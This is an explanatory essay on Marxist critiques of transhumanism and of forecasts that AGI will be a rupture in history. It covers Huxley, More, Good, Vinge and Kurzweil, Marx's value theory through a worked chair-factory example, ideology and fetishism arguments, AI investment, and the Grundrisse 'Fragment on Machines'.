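# Marxist critiques of transhumanism and of the claim that AGI will be a rupture in human history

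## What do transhumanists and AGI forecasters claim, and what ideas do Marxists use to judge it?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. It became an organised movement in the late 1980s. Some of its best-known supporters place their hopes in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build such a machine, and some of their leaders say it is close. Marxists follow Karl Marx (1818–1883) in explaining a society chiefly by how its members produce things and who owns the means of producing them. Many have criticised both the movement and the forecasts as products of capitalism, while a minority share the hopes and object mainly to private ownership of the technology.

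Writers on every side tend to conflate four predictions: that machines will surpass people in intelligence, that human work will end, that ageing will end, and that minds will leave their bodies. The predictions have separate origins, and a person can accept any one of them while doubting the others.

### Where the four claims come from

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), the British biologist Julian Huxley wrote that humanity had become something like the managing director of evolution, without being asked whether it wanted the job. He thought that most people live far below their capacities. His remedies were education, better health and living conditions, handsome towns, a population policy and techniques for developing the inner life. In his account, people would transcend themselves as a species, with "man remaining man".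 He did not mention thinking machines.

The philosopher Max More gave "transhumanism" its present meaning in a 1990 essay. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he says the movement coined the term independently and learned only years later that Huxley had used it. His definition covers philosophies of life whose adherents want to use science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its "currently human form". In his account, humanists rely on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists also want to change human biology. More adds that transhumanism sets a direction but doesn't depend on any specific prediction about means or dates. A transhumanist therefore need not expect AGI soon, and people who do expect it soon may dread it.

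The computing pioneer Alan Turing claimed in 1951 that machines would surpass people, and others had made the claim before him. Later forecasters built on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it would design better machines than people can, those would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, and believed that human survival depended on building it early.

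Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a lecture for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He called the event the Singularity, after which machines or enhanced minds would improve themselves so fast that nobody could foresee what follows. He also thought that no government could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

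Vinge treated this as a break in history by analogy with human origins. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind faster than ours by a similar margin would begin a period as foreign to people as human life is to animals, so he described "a point where our models must be discarded".

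The word "rupture" comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history" in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He extrapolated from the claim that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If so, the first decade of the century brings 20 years of progress at the 2001 pace, the tenth brings 10,240, and the whole century brings a little over 20,000. Kurzweil noted that this growth stays finite and has no mathematical discontinuity. The curve would look vertical only to people whose brains stay as they are and who cannot keep up. Unlike Vinge, he thought that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity, and that the civilisation which emerges will still be a human one.

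In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity would transform the concepts that give meaning to people's lives, from business models to death. A rupture in this strong sense is a change after which the concepts that described earlier human history no longer apply. Whether such a rupture will happen matters a good deal to Marxists, because "class", "wage" and "capital" are among the concepts that would no longer apply.

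Vinge treated the end of work as a consequence of machine intelligence. He expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs until the old prediction of "true technological unemployment" finally came true. Some definitions of AGI link machine intelligence to work more closely, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several. In 1997, Mark Gubrud defined AGI as systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reporters also described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would arrive once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

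Other researchers define AGI without reference to the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), ask whether a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

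The disagreement matters more now that companies say they have reached AGI or are close to it. The journalist George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that OpenAI had declared that AGI might have come, or be about to come, with the model Astra. Musser found that researchers disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because a system that handles language can take on an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, does not apply the term to systems that must read most of the internet to learn what people learn from far less. These disagreements are partly about a word, but they show that "AGI is here" and "human work is ending" are different claims, and that evidence for one can be far from enough to establish the other. A machine might pass every test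 of adult cognition while employers kept hiring people because they cost less or because the job requires manual work.

The hope of ending ageing is much older than AI. More finds it in the European alchemists, who searched for an elixir of life from the 13th century on, and later in the Marquis de Condorcet. In a book published in 1795, a year after his death, Condorcet asked whether the span between birth and natural decay might one day have no assignable limit. A 2003 transhumanist FAQ called for widely available technologies "to eliminate aging" and to enhance human capacities. Kurzweil tied the aim to the Singularity, writing that people would be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living for ever.

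Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs without the body. The usual case for it rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state such as a belief consists in how it responds to the senses, affects other mental states and produces behaviour. If that is right, what a mind is made of matters only insofar as the material can perform these functions. Max More gives the example of gradually replacing neurons with synthetic parts that work equally well, after which the same mind and personality might persist in a brain that is no longer biological. Some critics see a belief in souls here, but More replies that a functionalist always requires some physical thing to run the mind.

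Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, turned the idea into a research programme after a workshop in 2007. A scanner would record a brain in fine detail, software would convert the record into a working model of its cells and connections, and a computer would run the model. They thought the technology might offer backup copies and "digital immortality" if people could settle the ethical questions and decide whether the copy is the same person.

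### Value and surplus value in a chair factory

Marx's economics starts from the commodity, a thing people produce in order to sell. A wooden chair is useful because someone can sit on it, but it also exchanges for coats or iron in definite proportions. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx asked what such different things have in common that allows this, and answered that all of them are products of labour. The value of a chair, in his sense, is the socially necessary labour time it represents, meaning the time it takes to make one with the normal equipment, skill and effort of the period, so a clumsy carpenter who needs twice as long does not produce a chair worth twice as much.

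In one day, ten people work eight hours each and make 40 chairs, using up £2,000 worth of wood, glue and electricity. The machines cost £1 million and will last 2,500 working days, so each day's wear amounts to £400. If one hour of socially necessary labour corresponds to £20, the £2,400 of materials and wear represents 120 hours that loggers, power-station staff and machine builders worked earlier. Marx called this dead labour. The ten people's 80 hours are living labour.

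In Marx's theory, dead labour only passes its existing value on to the chairs. Living labour alone adds new value, here 80 hours or £1,600. The day's output is therefore worth £4,000, or £100 a chair.

The owner pays the workers less than £1,600. A worker sells labour-power, the capacity to work for a day. Marx argued that labour-power, like any other commodity, has a value, equal to the labour time that goes into the food, housing, schooling and other things that keep workers able to work and raise the next generation. If those things take four hours a day to produce, the daily wage is £80. But the owner has bought the whole working day, and in eight hours a worker adds £160 of value. The other £80 is surplus value, which Marx held to be the source of profit.

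| | Money | Labour time |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and wear of machines (c) | £2,400 | 120 hours |
| Wages (v) | £800 | 40 hours |
| Surplus value (s) | £800 | 40 hours |
| Value of the day's chairs | £4,000 | 200 hours |

The workers in this example receive the full value of what they sell, so nobody has been cheated, yet the owner still ends the day £800 ahead. Marx wanted to show that exploitation does not depend on low pay or fraud and would continue even under perfectly fair bargaining.

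The letter c stands for constant capital, called constant because its value reappears unchanged in the product, and v stands for variable capital, which returns more than its own value. The ratio c/v is the organic composition of capital, and in the chair factory it is 3. If new machines let five people make the same 40 chairs, the wage bill falls to £400, spending on machinery rises, and the ratio more than doubles. Marx expected competition to push owners in this direction. AGI would take the trend to its limit, with v close to zero.

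Actual prices do not match values one for one, and Marx never thought they did. In the third volume of *Capital* he argued that competition between industries makes prices differ from values. The chair factory example leaves this out.

### Alienation, ideology and mode of production

Alienation is the condition in which people's own work, products and powers become foreign to them and rule over them. Marx described four aspects of it in the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844, notebooks that were not published until 1932. The first is workers' alienation from what they produce. The chairs that workers make belong to the owner, and the money from selling them pays for machines that will set the workers' pace or replace them. The more the workers produce, the stronger the power over them becomes.

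The work itself is also foreign to workers. Someone else decides what they make, how and how fast, and they do it for the wage and their time after work.

Marx also thought that such work cuts people off from what is distinctively human, which he called species-being. Bees and beavers build too, but only to meet their immediate needs. People can reflect on what they are making, make things for strangers and care whether a chair is beautiful. Factory work turns this ability into a mere way of staying alive. Finally, it sets workers against the owner, who takes what they make and controls their day, and against one another, because they compete for jobs.

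A cheerful chairmaker can still be alienated in all four respects, because alienation is not chiefly a mood. Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels later broadened the idea in *The German Ideology*, writing that when people do not divide up their work voluntarily, "man's own deed becomes an alien power opposed to him". *Transhumanism and Marxism*, by the media scholar James Steinhoff (2014), discusses this passage alongside transhumanist hopes. Steinhoff also emphasizes the passive side of Marx's view of human beings, who actively change the world but also depend on things outside themselves, from water to other people's company.

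Marxists use "ideology" to mean ideas that present the interests or arrangements of a particular class or period as natural, universal or inevitable. Marx and Engels wrote that "life is not determined by consciousness, but consciousness by life," and the wage slip in the chair factory is a small example. It reads "eight hours, £80", as if the owner had paid for every hour. Worker and owner may both sincerely believe this, so calling the belief ideological does not mean accusing either of them of lying. On Marx's account, the belief comes from the form of payment itself, and it also suits the owner because the slip leaves out the four unpaid hours.

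A mode of production is a way of organising production together with the property and class relations that go with it. A serf who owed a lord days of carpentry, a slave and a wage worker could all make the same chair with nearly the same tools, but they would work under different rules about who owns the workshop and what entitles someone else to part of their work. Feudalism and capitalism are modes of production, and Marx located the great breaks in history where one mode gives way to another. Steinhoff stresses that Marx considered technical progress a condition of liberation, because people who lack food, clothing and housing cannot be free.

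### Who counts as a Marxist critic

The people who use these concepts include economists, philosophers, academics in other fields and writers for socialist parties, and they disagree about basic matters. Some economists regard the labour theory of value as the core of Marx's work. The philosopher G. A. Cohen and the economist John Roemer, who worked within the Marxist tradition, rejected it and tried to explain exploitation without it. The French philosopher Louis Althusser held that the 1844 manuscripts, where Marx developed his idea of alienation, belong to a phase he outgrew, while many others consider alienation Marx's most valuable idea. A critic may therefore use Marx's theory of value against AGI forecasts without accepting his theory of alienation, or the reverse.

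Transhumanists are equally hard to place politically. More's early circle favoured a form of free-market anarchism, but in a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, cited by Steinhoff, 47% of respondents called themselves left-wing.

Other critics are on the left and borrow selectively from Marx. An essay in the online magazine Souciant uses his division between those who own capital and those who have only their labour-power to sell, but not his concept of surplus value. The essayist considers what would happen to the second group if AGI destroyed the market for labour-power, and argues that the need for labour, for all its hardships, gave people without property some bargaining power. The essayist objects to AGI's promoters mainly on political grounds, arguing that capitalist institutions leave no room for people to decide together which risks to run.

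## Why do Marxists call transhumanism a capitalist ideology?

Marxists who call transhumanism a capitalist ideology usually accept that people who hope to live for centuries are sincere. They object to what such hopes leave out and to who gains when other people share them. They make at least four separate arguments, some much better than others: that transhumanists imagine everything changing except capitalism, that they mistake social problems for defects of the body, that they describe owners' decisions as evolution, and that the promise of AGI brings a few companies money and power.

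The best-known forerunner of these critiques is *The Californian Ideology* (1995), an essay by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They described a mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics that had spread from the San Francisco Bay Area. Adherents of this ideology expected computer networks to weaken both big government and big business, leaving individuals free to deal with one another as they pleased. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that American taxpayers had paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet, largely through the defence budget. They argued that entrepreneurs who credited the market were misdescribing their own industry in a way that suited them. They also had More's Extropians in mind, and saw the wish to become post-human as a biological version of the privileges that skilled technical workers already enjoyed.

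### Everything changes except capitalism

In their introduction to a 2021 special issue of the Marxist journal New Proposals, James Steinhoff and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen observe that some of the most radical transhumanists assume capital will keep functioning through upheavals on a cosmic scale. Their example is Kurzweil, who, they say, expected even death to be transformed but still saw a need for "business models".

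The example is weaker than it sounds, because Kurzweil listed business models among the things the Singularity would transform. Steinhoff and Kjøsen's bibliography even includes a 2012 interview with him titled "Technology Will Achieve the Goals of Communism". But a transformed business model is still a way of making money, so a reader could easily conclude that any imaginable future would have firms, customers and profits.

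Steinhoff and Kjøsen find better evidence in what companies do. Since 2015 all the largest technology companies have turned to AI research, which the two editors call a practical transhumanism. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, set out to "solve intelligence" for the good of humanity. Elon Musk's Neuralink let a monkey play Pong through an interface wired to its motor cortex. In each case, a project to improve the human condition proceeds only through a firm that needs a return on its investment, and people come to confuse the two aims.

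Alexander Thomas (2024) argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that transhumanists tend to write in the abstract, partly because they expect technologies so radical that present social conditions will cease to matter. But property will not disappear just because a writer leaves it out. Suppose a company patents a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to life. Unless somebody changed the law, existing law rather than biology would determine what the company may charge, whether a landlord may collect rent for the extra thirty years, and at what age the tenants may stop working.

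Transhumanists can reply that they disagree among themselves about these questions. Thomas himself divides them into a techno-libertarian wing, associated with Silicon Valley, that stresses each person's right to upgrade, and a techno-progressive wing, led by James Hughes, that wants the benefits to reach everyone. Several early enthusiasts were socialists. Even billionaires such as Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have named Iain M. Banks as preferred reading, and his Culture stories depict a society with no need for money. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026), Boucher and McAvan see this as a borrowed utopia that serves to justify dislocation and authoritarian politics in the present.

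So the argument fails as a claim about transhumanists in general. Steinhoff and Kjøsen do not make that claim, since they call the opposition between Marxism and transhumanism "contingent and historical". It is still fair to criticize many of the movement's most influential voices for leaving property out of their forecasts, in which present owners then keep what they have by default.

### Social problems and defective bodies

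Critics also object to where transhumanists look for the causes of suffering. Thomas quotes the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce's claim that "only hi-tech solutions can ever eradicate suffering from the world". Thomas sees this as an engineer's way of thinking, which treats life as a problem and reason as a tool for solving it. He also notes that transhumanists write most about what they can measure, such as lifespan and intelligence, and much less about wellbeing, which is harder to measure.

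*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices calculate workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically dismiss those who fall behind. When a worker can't keep up, the problem can be described as a body that tires too soon or a pace that is too fast. If the body is the problem, the remedy might be a stimulant, or one day an implant. Slowing the pace would cost the company money, so the company, which sets the pace, has an obvious reason to blame the body.

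Transhumanists answer that nobody would have to take the stimulant. They defend "morphological freedom", each person's right to modify their body or refuse to. Thomas points out that people who decide for themselves what counts as enhancement also take the blame when the decision goes badly. Sam Popowich, another contributor to the New Proposals issue, adds that workers compete with each other. Capitalism compares workers as quantities of average labour, and those who accept the technology would make those who decline it obsolete. If most of the warehouse staff take the stimulant, the company can raise the pace, and anyone who exercises the right to refuse loses their job. Marx made the same point about the wage contract, which both sides sign freely although only the employer can afford to walk away.

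Thomas develops this into what he calls an immanent critique, which judges a doctrine by the values its own adherents profess. He takes these values from Max More and Natasha Vita-More, who speak of a need for "inclusivity, plurality, and continuous questioning of our knowledge". After a chapter on the logic of advanced capitalism, he names three obstacles to these values. He argues that "data totalitarianism" (chapters 3 and 4) undermines the continuous questioning of knowledge, "transcendent conformity" (chapter 5) threatens plurality, and "systemic dehumanization" (chapter 6) makes inclusive development unlikely. In chapter 7, he sketches an alternative ethics that draws on the Frankfurt School philosopher Theodor Adorno.

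Thomas makes two claims that are in tension. He doubts that transhumanist values can be achieved if development continues under advanced capitalism, which leaves open whether they could be achieved under other conditions. He also holds that transhumanism is instrumentalist at its core, in that its adherents treat nature, including human nature, as material to reshape, and that this outlook reflects capitalism. His own historical account makes the second claim hard to defend, because he finds the same faith in technical mastery in the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who were socialists. If socialists can be just as instrumentalist, the attitude may come from modern science or the Enlightenment more than from capitalism.

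A simpler objection is that some defects of the body are biological. Sickle-cell disease results from an inherited mutation and would hurt people under any property system. Doctors can now treat it effectively by editing the patient's own cells, but the first such therapy went on sale in the United States at a list price above $2 million, which is a social barrier to treatment. The problems of old age also have both biological and social causes. Marxists therefore have no good argument against looking for technical remedies. They do have a fair one against Pearce's "only" when the cause of a problem is a work schedule, a landlord or a price. They can also fairly object that free choice doesn't settle the matter when people who refuse enhancement lose out to competitors.

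### Owners' decisions and the course of evolution

More described transhumanism as continuing the evolution of intelligent life, and Kurzweil treats technical progress as an extension of biological evolution. The British writer Winwood Reade wrote in similar terms long before them. In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), he foresaw the invention of immortality and the conquest of creation. According to Thomas, the scholar Christopher Coenen holds that Reade made British imperialism a step towards this future. On this reading, Reade presented conquest by particular people, for particular gains, as a stage in the development of the species.

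In O'Sullivan's account, the language of natural necessity now serves AI companies in a similar way. Executives say AGI is coming whether people like it or not. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research are left short of money and people. The prediction thus attracts resources that help make it come true, a process O'Sullivan calls "the manufacture of inevitability."

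Marxists call the error O'Sullivan describes fetishism, though he is not writing as a Marxist. Marx used the word for treating a relation between people as a property of a thing, as when a chair's price seems to belong to it in the way its weight does. *The Fetishism of AI*, a 2026 essay from the American socialist magazine Monthly Review that Janata Weekly reposted, applies the idea to machine learning. It argues that AI seems unstoppable because of two beliefs, that computation has a logic of its own and that market relations are natural. People who hold both beliefs will conclude that AI must come and that it must serve profit, and they will not see either conclusion as a political opinion.

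Some transhumanists have tried to replace the political terms in which critics might object. F. M. Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030, published a manifesto for "upwingers" in 1973, and Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska argued in 2014 that the division between left and right would give way to one between "up" and "down", for and against radical technology. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a later article by Thomas, describes the up side as primarily committed to technology that enhances intelligence in order to solve all other problems. On that scale, a worker who wants the machines under public ownership and a billionaire who wants to own them both count as "up".

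The strongest evidence that a fairly small number of people make these decisions comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, the company's main funder and cloud provider, had no formal control over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the decision was about profit. The employees' motives were surely more mixed, but evolution plainly played no part in the outcome.

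A defender could answer that the companies are under compulsion. Vinge thought a ban would be futile because of rivalry between states and firms, not because of anything in nature. Marxists can hardly dismiss this, since Marx held that competition forces individual owners to mechanise whether or not they want to. But an executive who says "we cannot stop" may be right only about the company, because a society can bind all the competitors at once through laws and treaties. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI permanently and direct the US government to seek treaties on the subject. Both measures are possible, though Congress may never pass such a bill and a treaty would be hard to enforce.

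The argument about evolution holds up better than the others, provided that critics who use it say "competition" where transhumanists say "nature" and admit how hard competition is to escape. It also does not depend on AGI being far away, because whether to build such a machine, and for whom, would be a political choice even if every forecast had been exact. O'Sullivan weakens the argument slightly by adding that forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades ever since the mid-20th century, with the date always slipping. That observation has aged badly now that OpenAI says AGI may already have arrived.

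### What the promise of AGI pays for

The price of a share depends on the profits that buyers expect. An investor who believes in Good's ultraintelligent machine might think that owning one would be worth $100 trillion. To that investor, a company's 2% chance of building it first would be worth $2 trillion even if the company had sold nothing, so this year's losses would seem minor.

AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI. Nathalie Maréchal (2026) writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* that when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch to investors rested on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or something beyond it. The company's market value was later above $2 trillion. New Left Review's *After AI* credits promises of "post-human intelligence" and miraculous productivity with driving American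 technology shares. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) add in *The Myth of AGI* that the term's vagueness helps companies, because nobody can hold them to a goal with no agreed meaning while they continue to receive private and public money.

*The Fetishism of AI* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together invested $150 billion in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. Twenty-one large American companies in other industries, including ExxonMobil, Walmart and the main carmakers, expected to invest a combined $180 billion that year.

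In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), Scott Timcke gives a Marxist explanation of why so much money was available to invest in AI. He begins with overaccumulation, which occurs when owners have more capital than they can invest at their usual rate of profit. Some of it moves into finance and bets on the future. Timcke combines this with the historical sociologist Giovanni Arrighi's argument that leading powers turn from production and trade to finance as their dominance nears its end, as the Dutch and the British did before the Americans. On this reading, AI investment is more a response to a crisis than the start of a new age of growth.

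Timcke acknowledges that he relies on estimates to infer the weight of machinery in the leading AI companies' costs, because they had not published audited accounts. By his figures, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion by mid-2026, which looks like speculation. But business customers also raised its annual recurring revenue to $47 billion in the same period. A valuation of about twenty times revenue requires great confidence in the future, but some investors are probably paying for a product that customers already buy. Nobody has worked out how much of the valuation would vanish if investors stopped believing in AGI.

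The claim about power is harder to establish than the claim about money. In *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, first published in Monthly Review, Martin Hart-Landsberg (2026) describes a network of investors and founders around Peter Thiel, Musk and David Sacks, who all worked at the payments company PayPal. He links them and their peers to three beliefs that he regards as forms of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect AGI to arrive soon and to be a rupture in history. Effective Altruists share this expectation but fear an AGI with the wrong values. Effective Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, for the sake of vast numbers of future beings. Hart-Landsberg sees a practical programme beneath these fanciful ideas, much of which the billionaires have already won. It includes more fossil fuel production, corporate tax cuts, subsidies for chips and data centres,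 a military built around AI, and cuts to programmes against climate change and discrimination.

All of this may be accurate, but it does not show that the beliefs produced the policies. Oil companies and manufacturers lobbied for tax cuts and weaker environmental rules long before anyone spoke of AGI. Hart-Landsberg himself attributes much of the billionaires' success to President Trump sharing their agenda. The beliefs he groups together also support conflicting policies, since Effective Altruists want safety measures and Effective Accelerationists do not want to slow down for anything. Belief in AGI explains some of the policies better than others. A government that expects a decisive contest with China over AGI has a reason to subsidise data centres, but that expectation does not require it to end programmes against discrimination.

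O'Sullivan describes a subtler way for company leaders to gain power. By warning that their product might destroy humanity, they present themselves as reluctant guardians who need money, secrecy and freedom to act quickly. He argues that these warnings have also pulled regulation towards hypothetical disasters and away from workplace surveillance or biased software. His American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models. The example is awkward for him, because those duties fell on the companies that supposedly gain from the warnings, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the essay appeared. In the United States at least, the owners' political allies showed little interest in either kind of regulation.

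### The TESCREAL label

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a critique close to Hart-Landsberg's, though theirs is not specifically Marxist. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. According to Jacobin (2025), Torres thinks many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings with superintelligence to replace biological humans, and that this helps to explain their obsession with AGI. Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, makes their case at length and also ties the ideologies to eugenics. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres says the acronym was partly a way to avoid repeating all the long names.

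People inside the cluster have complained about the TESCREAL label. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, interviewed Torres and asked how many people he should suppose hold the whole bundle of views. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label tells us anything. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, objects when critics judge him by a label. These complaints seem right up to a point, because an acronym that covers seven movements invites readers to attribute one person's opinions to another. Wanting public funding for research on ageing does not commit someone to endorsing the replacement of humanity. Thomas's method is fairer because it at least ties the word "transhumanist" to something a person has argued for. He applies it to anyone who advocates radical enhancement, including people who, like Kurzweil, do not accept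 the name.

Marxists also dispute the causal claim in the TESCREAL argument. Gebru and Torres explain the race to build AGI largely by what its leaders believe. Marx and Engels held that life determines consciousness, which suggests that companies would pursue labour-saving machines whatever their founders believed, and that beliefs which suit this pursuit would then spread. Microsoft's and Amazon's spending fits this account, since shareholders want cheaper labour regardless of their philosophy. OpenAI fits it less well, at least at the start, because its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to benefit humanity, a choice that the hope of profit explains poorly. The events of 2023 suggest that belief helped to found the organisation but that the interests of capital ultimately determined who would run it.

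### Whose interest, and whether it is true

The most serious objection to the whole charge is that showing a belief serves somebody's interest does not show that it is false. A drug company profits when people believe that its vaccine works, but clinical trials still decide whether it does. Phillips makes this point against fellow leftists who dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. He writes that the moral of the boy who cried wolf is that "wolves are real", and that suspecting a motive cannot replace examining the evidence.

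He adds that many of the people who raise the alarm have little to gain. They include independent academics, the governor of the Bank of England and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic while warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, a newsletter essay written a week after Phillips's article, Brian Merchant (2026) argues that the fear of extinction puts Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to make large profits. Merchant can be right about who profits even if Coxon's warning is sincere and correct.

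A Marxist can accept the objection and still keep much of the critique. When a speaker gains from a belief, listeners have reason to trust that speaker's word less and to ask for evidence that others can check. This caution matters a lot for an executive's private forecast and hardly at all for a result that outsiders can reproduce. It also applies to critics, who have readers and reputations to keep. By the same rule, transhumanism's ancestry can't refute it. Thomas cites Susan Levin, who calls Anglo-American eugenics the closest antecedent of transhumanism, and Hart-Landsberg also traces the movement to eugenics. That ancestry is a reason to watch for talk of better and worse kinds of people, but it doesn't establish whether a gene therapy works or whether parents should be free to refuse it.

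The argument about investment therefore explains why AGI is promised so loudly and funded so well, but it does not show that the promise is false. O'Sullivan overreaches when he says that the fundamental question is "who benefits from making us believe it is" coming. People who may lose their jobs also need to know whether the machines will arrive. *The Fetishism of AI* draws a comparison with the American railway boom of the 19th century, which may work against critics of AI, because the trains ran even though the railways' promoters exaggerated, took public money and ruined many of their investors.

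## Would the end of work under AGI be the liberation Marx wanted?

Many people who expect AGI also expect it to free humanity from work. Marx hoped machinery would do something similar, yet most Marxists distrust the promise. Much of the disagreement arises because "the abolition of labour" can mean at least three things.

The end of work can mean the end of toil, when a society meets its members' needs with very little work that people do only because they have to. It can also mean the end of wage labour, the social relation in which people who own no workplace must sell their labour-power to people who do. Chairmakers who buy out their boss and run the workshop together have escaped wage labour, even if they still sand chair legs for ten hours a day. Finally, it can mean the end of employers' need for workers, when owners can produce and sell without hiring anyone.

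AGI could end employers' need for workers without ending toil or wage labour. Suppose the owner of the chair factory dismisses all ten workers and installs machines that do the same work for £30 a day per worker replaced. The ten still own no machines and each needs about £80 a day to live on, so they have to look for someone else to buy their labour-power when few people want it. Some will dig vegetable plots, and others will clean houses for less than it costs to hire a cleaning robot. The factory makes as many chairs as before with no human effort, but the ten work at least as hard as they did there, for a worse living.

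### The Fragment on Machines

Marxists who see promise in automation usually turn to a few pages on machinery in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx drafted in the winter of 1857–58 to clarify his own ideas. The notebooks were not published until 1939, and a complete English translation did not appear until 1973. Matteo Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* recounts how the pages on machinery became famous after the Italian journal Quaderni Rossi printed them in 1964 as the "Fragment on Machines". Radicals have since used them to interpret assembly-line robots, office computers, the dot-com crash of 2000 and now AI.

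Marx distinguishes tools from machines. A carpenter uses a chisel to apply his own skill to the wood. In an automated factory the machine has the skill, and workers watch over it and guard against interruptions. They don't understand the science behind it, so they experience that science as "an alien power". Marx adds that capital benefits from society's scientific progress for free. Knowledge built up over generations looks like a property of the machines, and so belongs to their owners.

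Marx called society's knowledge, once it has become a direct force of production, the "general intellect". He used the phrase once, in English, and Pasquinelli traces it to the socialist William Thompson, who argued in 1824 that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers. Pasquinelli also stresses Marx's debt to the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who held that a new machine imitates an earlier division of labour. Managers first split a job into steps so simple that a mechanism can take them over. Language models depart from this pattern, because they could learn from finished translations without anyone first breaking translators' work into simple motions. But they fit Marx's idea of the general intellect better than a spinning machine does, because developers trained them on what millions of people had written.

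Marx then argues that as industry develops, output depends less and less on how long people work. If one person watched over a factory that made 4,000 chairs in an eight-hour day, each chair would take about seven seconds of living labour, and the length of the working day would have almost no bearing on how many chairs society could have. Labour time would then no longer be a sensible measure of wealth, and Marx expected production for exchange to break down. He calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it reduces labour time to a minimum while keeping it as the measure and source of wealth. In his view the true measure is disposable time, the hours people have left for their own development. He quotes an 1821 pamphlet whose writer considered a nation truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

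In the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote that capital tends to turn the free time it creates into surplus labour, and that free time will grow for everyone only once the workers take possession of their own surplus labour. He did also write that capital "works towards its own dissolution", but some readers overlook his condition and assume that enough automation would dissolve capitalism by itself. Machinery stays useful after it stops being capital, so people who owned it in common could use it to shorten everyone's working day. On this argument, toil ends for everyone only if wage labour ends too.

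AGI raises a difficulty that Marx did not face. In the Fragment, the worker steps to the side of production but remains its "watchman and regulator", and a person who watches over a factory can also stop it. A machine that could do nearly all intellectual work could do the watching too. The people whom Marx expected to take over production would then no longer be needed in it, and they would lose most of the bargaining power that the need for their labour gave them.

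The Fragment is also shaky evidence of what Marx finally believed. Pasquinelli points out that Marx did not repeat its central hypothesis in *Capital*. *Marx against Marx*, an article in the journal tripleC, goes further and treats the Fragment as out of step with the rest of his thought. On this reading, its main theme is fixed capital, meaning long-lasting equipment such as machines, and this focus leads Marx to too narrow a view of labour and value. Neither objection refutes the argument about free time, but both are reasons not to treat the Fragment as Marx's settled prediction.

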